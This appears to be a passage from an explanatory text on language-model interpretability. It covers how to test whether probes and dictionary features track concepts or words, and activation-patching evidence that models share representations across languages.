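A probe for envy may detect words that often occur in texts about envy, since even the matched pairs of Abdelwahab and colleagues differ in vocabulary. A stricter test varies the words and the concept separately:

| | Envy present | Envy absent |
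|---|---|---|
| typical words | Ana was jealous of her sister's job. | Ana bought a paint called Jealous Green. |
| other words | Ana wished that the job had gone to her and not to her sister. | Ana drove her sister to the new job. |

A probe that detects envy should give high values to both sentences in the left column, while one that detects words should give high values to both in the top row. The two probes would be hard to tell apart on an ordinary test set, because most texts there resemble the top-left or bottom-right sentence.

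Translation changes nearly all the words, so a researcher can train the probe on English and test it on other languages without retraining it. Kantamneni and colleagues' feature for living rooms failed this test in French. Passing is less conclusive if the languages share vocabulary, as English and French share "ambition", so Russian or Chinese would be a better choice. A failure is also ambiguous, because the model may be too weak in the other language to represent the concept.

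*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) applies this idea to dictionary features. A feature whose label describes a text's content should respond to that content however it is written. The researchers take features that respond to both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, discard those whose labels describe surface form, and count how often the rest fail to respond to other versions of the sentence. Requiring a response in both languages already removes features specific to English, so a low failure rate wouldn't extend to labels in general.

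### Representations shared across languages

Some representations in language models do seem to be independent of any one language. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler et al., 2024) tested this with activation patching, which, like an interchange intervention, swaps activations between runs. Suppose one prompt asks for the Italian word for "book" and another for the Chinese word for "lemon". Copying the last token's activation vector from the first run into the second at a middle layer tends to produce the Italian word for "lemon". Copying it at a later layer produces the Italian word for "book". The model therefore determines the language before the concept, and the researchers could change either without changing the other.

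They also replaced the activations for a word with the average of the activations for its translations in several languages. If each language had its own unrelated representation of "lemon", this average should have been useless. Instead, the models translated slightly better, possibly because averaging removes the ambiguity of individual words. For example, the French "banque", unlike the English "bank", can't mean the side of a river.

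Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It traces how the model names the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same dictionary features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, along with some language-specific features. Replacing the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, made the model give a synonym in each language. The languages shared the most features in the middle layers and few near the input and output. The shared features were still more directly connected to English words than to French or Chinese ones.

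These interventions show that a model can represent "lemon" or "small" separately from the word it reads and the word it writes. But every language tested has a common word for each of these concepts, so the results provide little evidence about concepts that have no word. A shared representation could also still follow the boundaries of English words.

Colours would allow a more direct test. Russian has separate everyday words for light blue ("goluboy") and dark blue ("siniy"), while English speakers call both "blue". A researcher could copy the activations for each Russian word into an English prompt that asks for objects of that colour. If the model named the sky for one and a navy uniform for the other, the shared representation would preserve a distinction that is absent from the English word.
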